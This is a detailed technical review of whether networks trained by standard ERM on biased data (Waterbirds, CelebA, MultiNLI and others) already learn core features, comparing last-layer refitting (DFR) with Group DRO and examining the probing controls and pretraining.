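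The network in the last row of the table trained on birds against grey, so it could not have learned that water goes with waterbirds. It still scored only 75.2% on ordinary images, about the same as the network that had learned the correlation. Unfamiliar backgrounds can evidently lower accuracy as much as misleading ones, so low worst-group accuracy does not by itself prove reliance on a spurious correlation. The correlation is still the likelier cause for the network trained at 95%, because its training images had the same kinds of backgrounds as the test images, and worst-group accuracy was 91.9% when the correlation was removed from training.

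The reversed task, classifying backgrounds, gives nearly the same pattern. The network's worst-group accuracy also fell to 77.4% and 36.1% as the correlation grew, and removing the bird raised it to about 93%. This suggests that ease of learning isn't the only reason networks depend on backgrounds, because if it were, a network trained to classify backgrounds should rely little on the bird. However, the network trained on empty backgrounds lost less than a point when birds appeared, while the bird network lost 20 points when backgrounds appeared, probably because the bird covers only a small part of the picture.

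#### Adding the two scores

One network is right about 94% of birds on grey but only 38.4% of the worst group on ordinary images. Kirichenko and colleagues explain this by what they call logit additivity, meaning that the bird's score and the background's score roughly add up, as in the toy case. Suppose the bird alone pushes the score toward the correct class by $m$, and a misleading background pushes it the other way by $p$. The network is then right on grey whenever $m > 0$ but right on the misleading background only when $m > p$, so the background causes errors on birds with $m$ between 0 and $p$. If the worst group involves the same kind of bird in both tests, these birds make up about 20% of the group for the network trained at 95% and about 56% for the network trained at 100%. A refit can correct these errors by making $p$ smaller relative to $m$.

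The evidence for additivity is a set of scatter plots of one trained network's scores. The bird's score correlated more strongly with the combined score than the background's did, and the two were uncorrelated with each other, as expected when the test set pairs birds and backgrounds evenly. Kirichenko and colleagues infer that the network processes bird and background nearly independently. That may be right, but the plots show only the weighted sum that the trained last layer computes. The scores could still add even if each individual feature responded to both bird and background.

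### Dominoes and ColorMNIST

All of these Waterbirds networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so the tests provide little evidence about where the features came from. The Dominoes experiments are more informative because the networks start from random weights. Each Dominoes image stacks two small pictures. The top half is a handwritten 0 or 1, which even a linear classifier can tell apart. The bottom half, which determines the label, is harder to classify and shows a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, depending on the dataset. Kirichenko and colleagues made the top half match the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images, trained a ResNet-20, and refitted its last layer on held-out images with balanced groups.

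The paper also tests the networks on images with the top half blacked out, but notes that black is not neutral. A 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so an empty top half may look like a 1, and the network could still be relying on that half. The grey backgrounds on Waterbirds might similarly have biased predictions toward one kind of bird. A strong bias would have lowered accuracy on the other kind, though, and the lower of the two accuracies was still about 94%.

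On all three datasets, when the top half matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, the refits came close to the accuracy of a network trained and tested on the bottom half alone. At 100%, the original networks had zero accuracy on the worst group because they relied entirely on the top half. Refitting still recovered high accuracy on the digits and the clothing, but not on the vehicles.

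Kirichenko and colleagues ran a transfer control to find out what these recoveries mean. They trained a network on the top digit alone, then refitted its last layer on images with both halves. The refitted network reached 92.1% accuracy on clothing, although its original training never required telling a coat from a dress. It reached 92.5% on 7s and 9s and 61.4% on vehicles, where guessing would give 50%.

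At 100% correlation, the control removes much of the evidence that networks learned the feature in training. On clothing and vehicles, networks that had seen both halves during training did about as well after refitting as the control. Clothing was linearly decodable from their features, but there is no sign that seeing clothing in training had helped. Features for recognizing a 0 or a 1, such as strokes and edges, were apparently enough. The networks clearly beat the control only on 7s and 9s, by 99% to about 92%. Below 100% correlation, they beat it on all three datasets, which makes sense because even 1% of mismatched images makes the bottom half useful during training.

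ColorMNIST covers more levels of correlation. Its five classes are pairs of digits. Each class has its own color in training, while the test images have random colors. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small convolutional network from scratch and measured worst-group accuracy before and after refitting.

| Color matches label in training | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99.5% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
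| ERM | 85.1 | 66.0 | 40.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| After refitting | 93.8 | 92.6 | 91.6 | 80.4 | 77.3 |

When color and label always coincided, refitting the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 77.3%, compared with 94.5% for a network trained with no correlation between them. The refitted accuracy falls steadily as the correlation rises, so decodability is a matter of degree, and a more reliable spurious feature seems to leave the network with worse features for the digits. Kirichenko and colleagues give no transfer control for the recovery from 0%. Given the Dominoes results, it would be unsafe to assume that the network learned everything the refit could decode from training on these images.

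### Networks that ignore or suppress a feature

Two papers from 2020 seem to contradict the claim that ERM networks learn core features. In one of them, *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues trained several standard image networks on images of a digit stacked with a vehicle, where either half alone fully predicted the label. Shuffling the vehicle halves among the test images left the scores essentially unchanged, but shuffling the digit halves reduced the networks to guessing. The vehicles would have been useful, since a network trained on them alone reached 95.4%.

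They also proved a result for a network with one hidden layer. One of its $d$ inputs separates the classes with a single threshold, another needs two thresholds, and the rest are noise. After training, the weights from the one-threshold input to the $k$ hidden units are close to $2/\sqrt{k}$ in size. The weights from the two-threshold input are smaller by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$ and have hardly moved from their random starting values.

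Kirichenko and colleagues reply that the stacked-image experiments used only a 100% correlation and measured only the network's output. Shuffling tests whether the network uses a feature, whereas refitting the last layer tests whether the feature can be decoded from the network's representation, so a network can fail one test and pass the other. This reply works for digits and clothing but is less convincing for vehicles, where refitting at 100% correlation did no better than the transfer control.

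A network can ignore the core feature even when the spurious feature's correlation with the label is below 100%. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, on synthetic data, the simple input allowed only 95% accuracy, while each of several harder inputs allowed 100%. Fully connected networks still used only the simple one. They scored about 95% on test data but 98% or more on training data, presumably because they had memorized the exceptions. Nobody refitted the last layer of these networks, so we don't know whether the harder inputs were decodable.

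The other challenge is harder to answer because it concerns decodability itself. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) fitted linear decoders to the frozen features of trained and untrained networks. On images of large letters made up of small letters, a decoder on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an older image network, identified either letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by chance. Training made the feature that served as the label easier to decode. It made irrelevant features harder to decode than before training, though decoders still identified them more often than chance.

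When two features both predicted the label perfectly, one always ended up much more decodable than the other. Color was more decodable than shape, and shape more than texture. In some layers of AlexNet, the less decodable feature was harder to decode after training than before, so training had partly removed a feature that predicted the label perfectly.

Hermann and Lampinen also trained a five-layer network on strings of 32 bits. A linear layer could read the easy feature, while the hard one required an XOR, which is true when two bits differ. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the network still relied on the easy one when that matched 80% of the time. The hard feature was reliably decodable only when the network was using it, and nonlinear decoders did little better than linear ones. Single input bits were still decodable with about 80% accuracy, so the network had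 partly kept the inputs to the XOR even though the result was not readable.

Kirichenko and colleagues accept that such cases exist, but argue that networks learn the core feature well in many practical problems. This is a reasonable reading of the benchmark results. "Already learned" is therefore a finding about particular datasets and networks, and one would have to check it again for a new dataset or network.

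*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) reports the opposite result from a later experiment on bit strings. It used parity features, which extend XOR to more bits. In one setup, a 4-bit spurious parity agreed with a 10-bit core parity 90% of the time. During training, some hidden units remained weighted toward the spurious bits, while others gradually developed large weights on the core bits. Refitting the last layer worked mainly by reducing the weights on the spurious units. Because the core units can be observed forming, this is direct evidence that training produced the core feature.

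The amount of data may explain part of the disagreement. Hermann and Lampinen trained on 256 examples, whereas Qiu and colleagues mostly used a continuous supply of fresh ones. Qiu and colleagues found that a spurious feature delays learning of the core feature, which does more harm when data is limited. But the two results can't be compared directly, because the core feature in Qiu and colleagues' experiments determined the label completely, while the hard feature in Hermann and Lampinen's did not.

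#### Why good features can get bad weights

A network may learn a reliable core feature without its last layer making full use of it. In *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022) propose that this happens because networks learn both simple and complex features but make many more copies of the simple ones. They trained a small network to tell handwritten 1s from 5s, with red and green as a spurious cue. Of the 32 features before the last layer, 26 correlated at more than 90% with color and 4 with shape. Accuracy was 99.9% on images like the training set and 59.1% when the colors were random.

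The number of copies of a feature affects how much a linear classifier relies on it. When a linear layer can separate the training examples, gradient descent tends toward the maximum-margin solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights that still gives every example a score of at least 1 in the right direction. Spreading a total weight $t$ evenly over $d$ copies of a feature adds $d\,(t/d)^2 = t^2/d$ to that sum, while putting it all on a single copy adds $t^2$. In the example that Addepalli and colleagues analyze, two features are equally informative, but one appears $d$ times and the other appears once. Each of the $d + 1$ entries gets the weight $2/(d+1)$, so the copied feature has $d$ times as much influence as the other.

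Holstege and colleagues derive a more general version. If $v_k$ is the weight on direction $k$ after rescaling every direction to unit variance, and $\lambda_k$ is the original variance, the maximum-margin solution minimizes

$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

A layer therefore needs less weight on a high-variance direction to produce the same change in its output. Copying a feature is one way to create such a direction, because $d$ identical features with variance $\sigma^2$ form a direction with variance $d\sigma^2$. An ordinary L2 penalty also favors high-variance directions. On imbalanced data, where the spurious feature predicts the correct label for most examples, a layer can rely on that feature with little weight and fit the remaining examples using small coincidental patterns.

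This plausibly explains how a feature can be present but badly weighted. However, the maximum-margin solution is an idealization. Hill and colleagues refitted last layers by gradient descent and found that they converged to it extremely slowly.

### Could the refit have learned the task itself?

Researchers who study language models call a classifier fitted to frozen features a probe, so a refitted last layer is a probe. A standing objection is that a probe may succeed either because the features encoded the property or because it learned the property from its own training data.

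Hewitt and Liang devised a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the features of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random tag and used the same tag wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorizing the tags. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points.

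Linear probes are thus safer, though 71.2% accuracy on random tags still reflects a lot of memorization. DFR offers less opportunity for memorization. The ELMo probes trained on nearly 40,000 sentences, and the same words reappeared in the test, while a Waterbirds refit uses 532 images, none of which is in the test set. Hewitt and Liang also found that suitable limits on training data and penalties on large weights could raise selectivity, and DFR uses both a small dataset and a strong penalty.

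Kirichenko and colleagues retrained different parts of the network on balanced validation data. On Waterbirds, retraining only the last layer gave a worst-group accuracy of 93.1%, while retraining every layer from scratch gave 35.6%. The balanced images are far too few to teach the task alone, so most of the accuracy must come from the frozen features. On CelebA, the same two methods gave 88.3% and 77.8%. Hair color is evidently easy to learn from a few hundred photographs, so its decodability is weaker evidence that the network had already learned it.

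The refit may still be assembling the core feature from general-purpose ones, as it seems to have done with clothing in the transfer control. A control task for Waterbirds could give each bird species a random label. If a refit did nearly as well on those labels, success on the real labels would show only that the features distinguish species, not that the network had learned what separates waterbirds from landbirds.

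Such a result would need careful interpretation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that features may still contain the information needed to predict random labels, because features that identify a word make its random tag easy to look up. In that paper's experiments, a probe found highly selective in other tests still scored 74.5% on a control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the labels can be encoded given the features, which reflects both the probe's final accuracy and how hard it is to reach. By that standard, the fact that DFR needs only a few hundred examples counts in its favor.

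A probe cannot show whether a model uses the information the probe finds. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes earlier work on "amnesic probing", in which researchers removed the information that a probe had found and measured how the model's behavior changed. They found that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the information mattered. For Waterbirds, the grey-background test provides the missing evidence about what the model uses.

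*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, uses a stricter standard for decodability, under which the same probe must still work, without retraining, on deliberately altered inputs. An ImageNet experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues comes close to this test. They refitted a network's last layer on objects pasted onto random photographic backgrounds, and accuracy also rose on objects pasted onto paintings. The refit had used no paintings, so the new layer had done more than learn to discount the backgrounds it was fitted on.

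## How refitting compares with full robust training

A successful refit shows that a linear layer can recover the core features, but not that those features are as good as the ones a network would learn from full robust training with Group DRO. In 2022, DFR roughly matched Group DRO on two of the three benchmarks. A more careful test later that year suggested an explanation for this result.

### The 2022 benchmark results

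A simple way to score DFR is to ask how much of Group DRO's advantage over ERM it recovers:

$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{A_{\text{DFR}} - A_{\text{ERM}}}{A_{\text{Group DRO}} - A_{\text{ERM}}}$$

Here $A$ is worst-group accuracy. A method scores 0% if it matches ERM and 100% if it matches Group DRO. The accuracies below are percentages from Kirichenko and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Worst group: ERM | Worst group: DFR | Worst group: Group DRO | Share of gap closed | Mean: ERM | Mean: DFR | Mean: Group DRO |
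|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 | 109% | 98.1 | 94.2 | 93.5 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 | 99% | 95.3 | 91.3 | 92.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 | 75% | 82.8 | 82.1 | 81.4 |

On Waterbirds, for example, DFR gained 18.0 points over ERM and Group DRO gained 16.5, which gives 109%.

The first two rows are close to ties. On CelebA the two methods differ by 0.6 points, or about one of the 180 photographs of blond men in the test set. DFR's 1.5-point lead on Waterbirds is large compared with the variation between DFR runs (a standard deviation of 0.2), but Kirichenko and colleagues give no such figure for Group DRO. DFR's 3-point shortfall on MultiNLI is more than four times the standard deviation of its runs, so it is probably real. Hill and colleagues found that equal groups are not the best mix for MultiNLI, which may be part of the reason.

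Text itself doesn't seem to be the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested DFR on CivilComments, where the task is to spot toxic online comments and the spurious feature is any mention of a group such as women or Muslims. DFR reached 70.1%, against 69.9% for Group DRO and 55.6% for ERM.

Both methods reduced mean accuracy, but DFR reduced it less than Group DRO on Waterbirds and MultiNLI and more on CelebA. DFR lost 3.9 points on Waterbirds, 0.7 on MultiNLI and 4.0 on CelebA, while Group DRO lost 4.6, 1.4 and 2.4. The 4.0-point loss on CelebA is a little uncertain because another table in the same paper gives DFR's mean accuracy as 89.6% instead of 91.3%, with the same worst-group accuracy.

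The trade-off between worst-group and mean accuracy depends on how the refit is done. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the Waterbirds network on reused training data instead of held-out data, worst-group accuracy was 2.7 points lower, but mean accuracy was 2.8 points higher, at 97.0%. Someone who cared about both measures might reasonably prefer to reuse the training data.

### Whether the comparison is fair

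DFR needs far fewer group labels than Group DRO. It uses only the validation labels, which number 1,199 on Waterbirds, 19,867 on CelebA and 82,462 on MultiNLI. Group DRO uses the same labels to choose settings, and also needs labels for the training examples, which number 4,795, 162,770 and 206,175 respectively. DFR uses 20%, 11% and 29% as many labels as Group DRO on the three datasets.

DFR fits parameters on examples that Group DRO never trains on. This matters most on Waterbirds, where the validation set has 133 waterbirds on land and 466 landbirds on water, compared with 56 and 184 in the training set. DFR therefore has more than twice as many minority examples for fitting the last layer as Group DRO has for training the whole network. Waterbirds is also the only one of the three benchmarks where DFR scores higher. On CelebA and MultiNLI, Group DRO has more minority examples than DFR,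 with 1,387 blond men compared with 182, and 1,521 examples of entailment with negation compared with 613.

As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained all its layers for ten passes over only the balanced validation images, without the benchmark's training set. Worst-group accuracy was 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, which closes 87% and 89% of the gap between standard training and Group DRO. DFR scored 3.6 and 3.9 points higher than this control. Matching Group DRO on these two benchmarks is therefore easier than it sounds, since a pretrained network and a few hundred balanced images are enough to close most of the gap.

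The comparison is cleaner when the competing methods get the same labels. The next table shows the share of the gap that each method closes, again calculated from Kirichenko and colleagues' accuracies.

| Method | Group-labeled data used for fitting | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | validation | 109% | 99% | 75% |
| Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA) | validation | 85% | 102% | 91% |
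| DFR on reused training data | training | 93% | 80% | 47% |
| DFR, minority groups left out of the ERM stage | training | 91% | 100% | 60% |
| ERM for the whole network on a balanced subset | training | 86% | 92% | 25% |

SSA (Nam et al., 2022) is the closest match to DFR. It uses the group-labeled validation set to infer group labels for the training examples, then trains the whole network with the inferred labels. Its worst-group accuracy is 89.0% on Waterbirds, 89.8% on CelebA and 76.6% on MultiNLI. DFR is 3.9 points better on Waterbirds. SSA is 1.5 points better on CelebA, about the size of the run-to-run variation, and 1.9 points better on MultiNLI, which exceeds that variation. However, SSA's mean accuracy on MultiNLI is lower, at 79.9% compared with 82.1% for DFR. Neither method is clearly ahead overall when both use the same labels.

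The other rows use the same labels as Group DRO, with training examples for fitting and validation examples only for tuning. DFR does worse when it reuses training examples, but when the ERM stage leaves out the minority groups, it matches Group DRO on CelebA, comes within 1.5 points of it on Waterbirds, and is 4.7 points behind on MultiNLI.

The last row shows the result of training the whole network on a balanced subset. For MultiNLI, balancing leaves only 9,126 of the 206,175 sentence pairs, and training on them closes just a quarter of the gap. DFR uses even fewer pairs to fit its last layer, 3,678 per fit, but its feature extractor has trained on the full imbalanced set and evidently learned something useful from it.

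The published comparison is reasonably fair on CelebA and somewhat biased in DFR's favor on Waterbirds. On MultiNLI, DFR trails Group DRO whichever labels it uses.

### Refitting the features from both kinds of training

Even with equal labels, the scores in these comparisons depend on both the features and the last layer, so two networks with equal scores could still differ in the quality of their features. Izmailov and colleagues separated the two factors by refitting the last layers of the robustly trained and ERM networks on the same balanced validation data. If robust training produces better core features, the robustly trained network should score higher than the ERM network after refitting.

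Izmailov and colleagues took some care to make Group DRO perform well. Their version adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$ and $C$ is a constant to tune (not the penalty constant in DFR). This correction gives more weight to small groups, whose training loss tends to underestimate their test loss. With $C = 3$, it adds 0.40 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.05 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. On Waterbirds and CelebA, they tried at least 18 combinations of settings, each requiring a full training run, and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. They did not tune ERM for worst-group accuracy.

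These are worst-group accuracies in percent. "Stopped early" refers to the network saved at the point in training when its worst-group accuracy on validation data was highest.

| Training | Last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | original | 68.9 | 44.0 | 67.5 | 61.0 |
| ERM | refitted | 91.1 | 89.4 | 72.6 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO, stopped early | original | 90.7 | 90.6 | 73.5 | 80.4 |
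| Group DRO, stopped early | refitted | 89.9 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| Group DRO, full length | original | 68.5 | 66.3 | 70.1 | 70.6 |
| Group DRO, full length | refitted | 88.2 | 90.4 | 71.8 | 80.2 |

On Waterbirds, refitting raised ERM from 68.8% to 91.1% and lowered Group DRO from 90.6% to 90.0%. (These figures come from the paper's text and differ from its table by a tenth of a point.) Before refitting, Group DRO led ERM by 21.8 points on Waterbirds, 46.6 on CelebA and 6.0 on MultiNLI. Afterwards, it trailed by 1.2 points on Waterbirds and led by 1.7 on CelebA and 0.7 on MultiNLI. Izmailov and colleagues also tested simpler methods that give rare groups or classes more weight, and added datasets of satellite images and chest X-rays. Across all six datasets, no form of robust training they tried beat ERM by more than 1 to 2 points after refitting.

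They infer that Group DRO does well mainly because it learns a better last layer. Nearly all of its advantage over standard training disappears once both networks have refitted last layers. Refitting also doesn't improve the best Group DRO networks, which suggests that their last layers were already close to the best available. Refitting does help on the satellite images, but the validation and test images there are from later years than the training images, so it also adapts the network to newer images.

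In the last two rows of the table, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 22.2 points lower on Waterbirds and 24.3 points lower on CelebA with full-length training than with early stopping. After refitting the last layer, the differences were only 1.7 and 0.7 points. Long training therefore seems to damage the last layer's weights much more than the features.

Weight decay, the penalty on large weights that Sagawa and colleagues found important for Group DRO, shows a similar pattern in ERM networks. Among the strengths Izmailov and colleagues tried on CelebA, ERM with no weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy before refitting, about 5 points below the best, and the highest afterward. In such cases, regularization apparently helps by constraining the last layer.

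#### How far the inference goes

The evidence is weakest on MultiNLI. The best Group DRO network that Izmailov and colleagues trained there reached 73.5%, 4.2 points below the 77.7% in the earlier comparison. They could only refit the features they had, and a better Group DRO run might have better features. Their refitted ERM nearly equals Group DRO on MultiNLI partly because this baseline is weaker. It scored 72.6%, somewhat below the 74.7% that Kirichenko and colleagues reported for refitted ERM.

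Refitting also doesn't always find the best last layer, as Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge. On CivilComments, it lowered Group DRO from 80.4% to 77.3%, but the original last layer was also linear, so those features could support at least 80.4%. Using the better of the two last layers for each network doesn't change the conclusion much. Early-stopped Group DRO then trails ERM by 0.4 points on Waterbirds and leads by 1.7 on CelebA, 0.9 on MultiNLI and 1.6 on CivilComments.

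Applying Group DRO to the last layer alone, with the same training data, cannot be relied on to match Group DRO on the full network. This approach did poorly in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, although on weaker features. DFR on reused training data also fell 8.2 points short of Group DRO on CelebA. ERM features may support a good last layer that is hard to find from examples the network has already fitted. Izmailov and colleagues' advice that practitioners can concentrate on the last layer therefore depends on having suitable held-out data.

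### Giving robust features a biased last layer

If Group DRO's benefit is mostly in the last layer, replacing that layer with one trained on biased data should remove the benefit. Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) ran this test in *BiasFlow* on CelebA with ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. They froze each trained feature extractor and fitted one new last layer on the ordinary, imbalanced training data and another on group-balanced validation data. They also fitted a linear classifier to predict gender from the same features.

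The table gives averages over three runs, in percent. The first three result columns show worst-group accuracy for hair color, and the last shows plain accuracy for gender.

| Feature extractor | Original last layer | New layer, imbalanced data | New layer, balanced data | Gender classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 43.9 | 40.0 | 83.3 | 93.2 |
| Group DRO | 86.3 | 40.7 | 81.3 | 92.5 |
| Group DRO with alignment penalty | 88.0 | 64.1 | 84.4 | 72.2 |

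With a new last layer trained on imbalanced data, the Group DRO network fell from 86.3% to 40.7%, almost the same as ERM's 40.0%. The two were also similar with a layer trained on balanced data, at 81.3% and 83.3%, which repeats the finding of Izmailov and colleagues on a smaller network. The imbalanced result also shows that, on CelebA, Group DRO features give almost no protection against relearning the shortcut.

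The third row shows that features can offer some protection. Deng and colleagues added a penalty during training that pulls together the average feature vectors of men and women with the same hair color. If $\mu_{c,s}$ is the average feature vector for hair color $c$ and gender $s$, the penalty for two hair colors and $d$ features is

$$L_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c}\frac{\lVert \mu_{c,\text{man}} - \mu_{c,\text{woman}}\rVert^2}{d}.$$

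With this penalty, Group DRO features reached 64.1% under the layer trained on imbalanced data, and gender became harder to decode. But the score with the balanced layer rose only from 81.3% to 84.4%, which is well within the variation between runs. A balanced refit therefore misses a real difference between these two extractors. It measures whether hair color is available to a last layer fitted on suitable data, but it is a poor measure of how readily another last layer would use gender. When refitted ERM and refitted Group DRO score the same, their features may still differ in ways like this.

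Deng and colleagues caution that the balanced and imbalanced fits use different optimization methods as well as different data, so the gap between them does not isolate the effect of the data. They call the comparison a "protocol stress test". The fall in worst-group accuracy from 86.3% to 40.7% does not prove that gender was the cause, because optimization and the strength of the hair-color signal can also affect this accuracy. The gender classifier does not prove it either, because it tests whether gender can be decoded, not whether the model uses it. The test also covers only one dataset, with three runs per method.

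Neither refitting nor robust training kept the network robust through further ERM training of all its layers on the imbalanced data. After 30 more passes, DFR fell from 80.6% to 43.7%, Group DRO fell to 42.6%, and Group DRO with the alignment penalty fell to 44.4%.

*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* reports a second test of this kind, and its results are harder to reconcile with the last-layer account. It trained all layers of a ResNet-50 with either ERM or Group DRO, then gave both networks an ordinary ERM last layer. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 39.6% with ERM features and 47.0% with Group DRO features, a modest difference that fits reasonably well with the BiasFlow result. On Waterbirds, it was 51.6% with ERM features and 73.8% with Group DRO features. If Group DRO had improved only the last layer, the new ERM layer should have lowered worst-group accuracy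 to ERM's level.

However, the ERM run used the Adam optimizer for 10 passes over the Waterbirds data, while the Group DRO run used gradient descent with momentum and weight decay for 20. The ERM result of 51.6% is more than 20 points below the 74.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues got from ERM. Much of the 22-point difference could therefore come from the ERM network's training settings. Training both networks with the same optimizer and then fitting both last layers on imbalanced data would show whether Group DRO improves the features on Waterbirds.

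### Later reruns of DFR

Izmailov and colleagues' own runs support nearly the same conclusion as the 2022 benchmark table. Refitted ERM closed 102% of the gap to Group DRO on Waterbirds, 97% on CelebA and 85% on MultiNLI, though the weaker Group DRO run raises the MultiNLI figure.

The 2026 reruns are less favorable to DFR on CelebA. With ResNet-50, Deng and colleagues got 49.1% for ERM, 81.3% for DFR and 88.0% for Group DRO, so DFR closed 83% of the gap between ERM and Group DRO. With ResNet-18, it closed 87%. On Waterbirds, ERM scored 79.0%, DFR 91.3% and Group DRO 88.8%. DFR therefore closed 126% of the gap, but that figure shouldn't be taken too literally because the gap was less than 10 points.

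Deng and colleagues compare their CelebA results with the wrong published numbers. One of their tables lists DFR's published accuracy as 92.9%, which is the Waterbirds figure, and another lists 80.7%, which is the CelebA figure for reused training data. The right comparison is 88.3%, so their DFR runs scored 7 to 8 points too low. They attribute the ResNet-18 shortfall to the smaller network and a different solver. The solver is a plausible explanation for ResNet-50 as well, since the L1 penalty and the averaging of several fits each added two or three points to the original CelebA result.

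In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, from November 2026, DFR scored lower still on Waterbirds, at 81.2% against the published 92.9%. On CelebA it reached 85.1% against the published 88.3%. The study did not replicate the original setup exactly. Its ERM stage made only 10 passes over the data, and on CelebA it used a random 30,000 of the 162,770 training photographs. The CelebA refit had only 81 blond men, compared with 182 in the original. The study also fixed the penalty strength in advance.

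DFR still improved on ERM in that setup, by 30.2 points on Waterbirds and 43.5 on CelebA. But its Waterbirds result is well below the 88.0% that DFR reached in the worst of Kirichenko and colleagues' eight ERM setups. A poorer extractor, a less careful refit, or both can apparently lower accuracy more than those setups suggested. Conversely, Izmailov and colleagues found that stronger pretrained models raised refitted accuracy by more than any choice between ERM and Group DRO.

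## Where the recovered features came from

If the choice of pretrained model matters more than robust training does, some of the features that refitting recovers may come from pretraining on ImageNet or text. The network could also have learned them during ERM training on the biased benchmark data, or the refit itself could have learned them from the balanced reweighting set. A successful refit is evidence that networks learn core features from biased data only to the extent that the features come from ERM training.

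### Pretraining and training on the benchmark

Kirichenko and colleagues ran several controls that each leave out a stage. All use a ResNet-50 and group-balanced validation data. The last two columns give worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Pretrained on ImageNet | ERM training on the benchmark | Layers fitted on the balanced set | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | last | 92.9 | 88.3 |
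| yes | no | last | 88.7 | 73.1 |
| no | yes | last | 53.9 | 85.0 |
| yes | no | all | 89.3 | 84.4 |
| no | no | all | 35.6 | 77.8 |

On Waterbirds, the recovered features come almost entirely from pretraining. A network pretrained on ImageNet and never fine-tuned on Waterbirds scores 88.7% with a retrained last layer, and ERM training on Waterbirds beforehand adds only 4.2 points. Without pretraining, the network scores 53.9% after the last layer is retrained, while random guessing would score about 50%.

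CelebA gives the opposite result. Leaving out ERM training lowers accuracy after refitting by 15.2 points, whereas leaving out pretraining lowers it by 3.3. The 3.3-point drop is uncertain because the standard deviation between runs is 2.1 points without pretraining and 1.1 with it.

The size of the training sets explains much of the contrast. Waterbirds has only 4,795 training images, which Kirichenko and colleagues suggest is too few for learning a useful feature extractor from scratch. CelebA has 162,770, 34 times as many. On Waterbirds, the network without pretraining had a mean accuracy of 88.0% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.9% before refitting, so it was classifying images almost entirely by their background. Refitting lowered its mean accuracy to 62.6%, presumably because the new layer relied less on the background and the features contained little information about birds to use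 instead.

The tasks probably matter as well. ImageNet's labels name the object in a photograph, so a network trained on them has to distinguish many kinds of things, including birds. A person's hair color is much less useful for predicting those labels.

On CelebA, ERM training on biased data taught the ResNet-50 features for hair color that a linear layer could not get from the ImageNet features. On Waterbirds, however, a successful refit mainly shows that the ImageNet features remained after the biased training and improved a little.

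The table lacks a useful control, which is to refit the last layer of a network with random weights. This would show how much a linear layer can do with untrained features. Hermann and Lampinen could identify letters from the features of an untrained network, which suggests that the control's accuracy could be well above chance.

### Training without minority examples

Kirichenko and colleagues' most striking evidence for ERM comes from the networks trained without minority groups, whose refits reached 89.9% on Waterbirds, 89.0% on CelebA and 73.0% on MultiNLI. The data left after removing those groups differs a lot between benchmarks, so these results alone don't show that networks learn the core feature even when it doesn't help them fit the training data.

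On CelebA, the only group removed was blond men. The training set still had 22,880 blond women and 71,629 women who were not blond, so a network had to learn about hair color to classify women correctly. MultiNLI is similar, because the 191,504 sentence pairs without a negation word cover all three labels. Removing its minority groups had almost no effect even on the worst-group accuracy of the original last layer. These experiments show that a network can learn the core feature from the majority groups and that refitting the last layer can extend it to the missing group, but they don't show that a network learns a feature that doesn't help it classify the training data.

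Waterbirds is a stricter test because, without the minority groups, bird and background agree in all 4,555 remaining images, so a network could classify every image correctly from the background alone. The refit reached 89.9%, but the ImageNet network with no training on Waterbirds had already reached 88.7%. The biased images thus appear to have added only about one point, though they may have added somewhat more, since the 89.9% came from a balanced set of 224 training images and the 88.7% from 532 validation images. Still, pretraining can account for most of the result, much as general-purpose strokes and edges accounted for the recovery of clothing in the Dominoes experiments.

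Biased training must also have connected the bird features to the label. In the grey-background test, a Waterbirds network trained without minority images classified about 94% of birds correctly with its original last layer. An ImageNet network has no output for "waterbird", so this connection could not have come from pretraining. When two features predict the label equally well, ERM can put weight on both, even though either would be enough.

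Removing the minority groups from CivilComments also removes all its counterexamples. The remaining toxic comments all mention a protected group, and the remaining non-toxic comments never do. ERM on this data had a worst-group accuracy of 8.4%, compared with 55.6% on the full training set. Refitting the last layer raised it to 66.5%, not far below the 70.1% that DFR reached with a network trained on all groups. But BERT may have been able to represent insults before it saw any of these comments. Kirichenko and colleagues' pretraining controls cover only Waterbirds and CelebA, so they can't show whether the features recovered here came from pretraining or from training on CivilComments.

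### What the balanced set contributes

There are too few balanced Waterbirds images for a model to learn the task from them alone. Training all layers on them gives 35.6% from random weights but 89.3% from ImageNet weights, so pretraining accounts for the 53.7-point difference.

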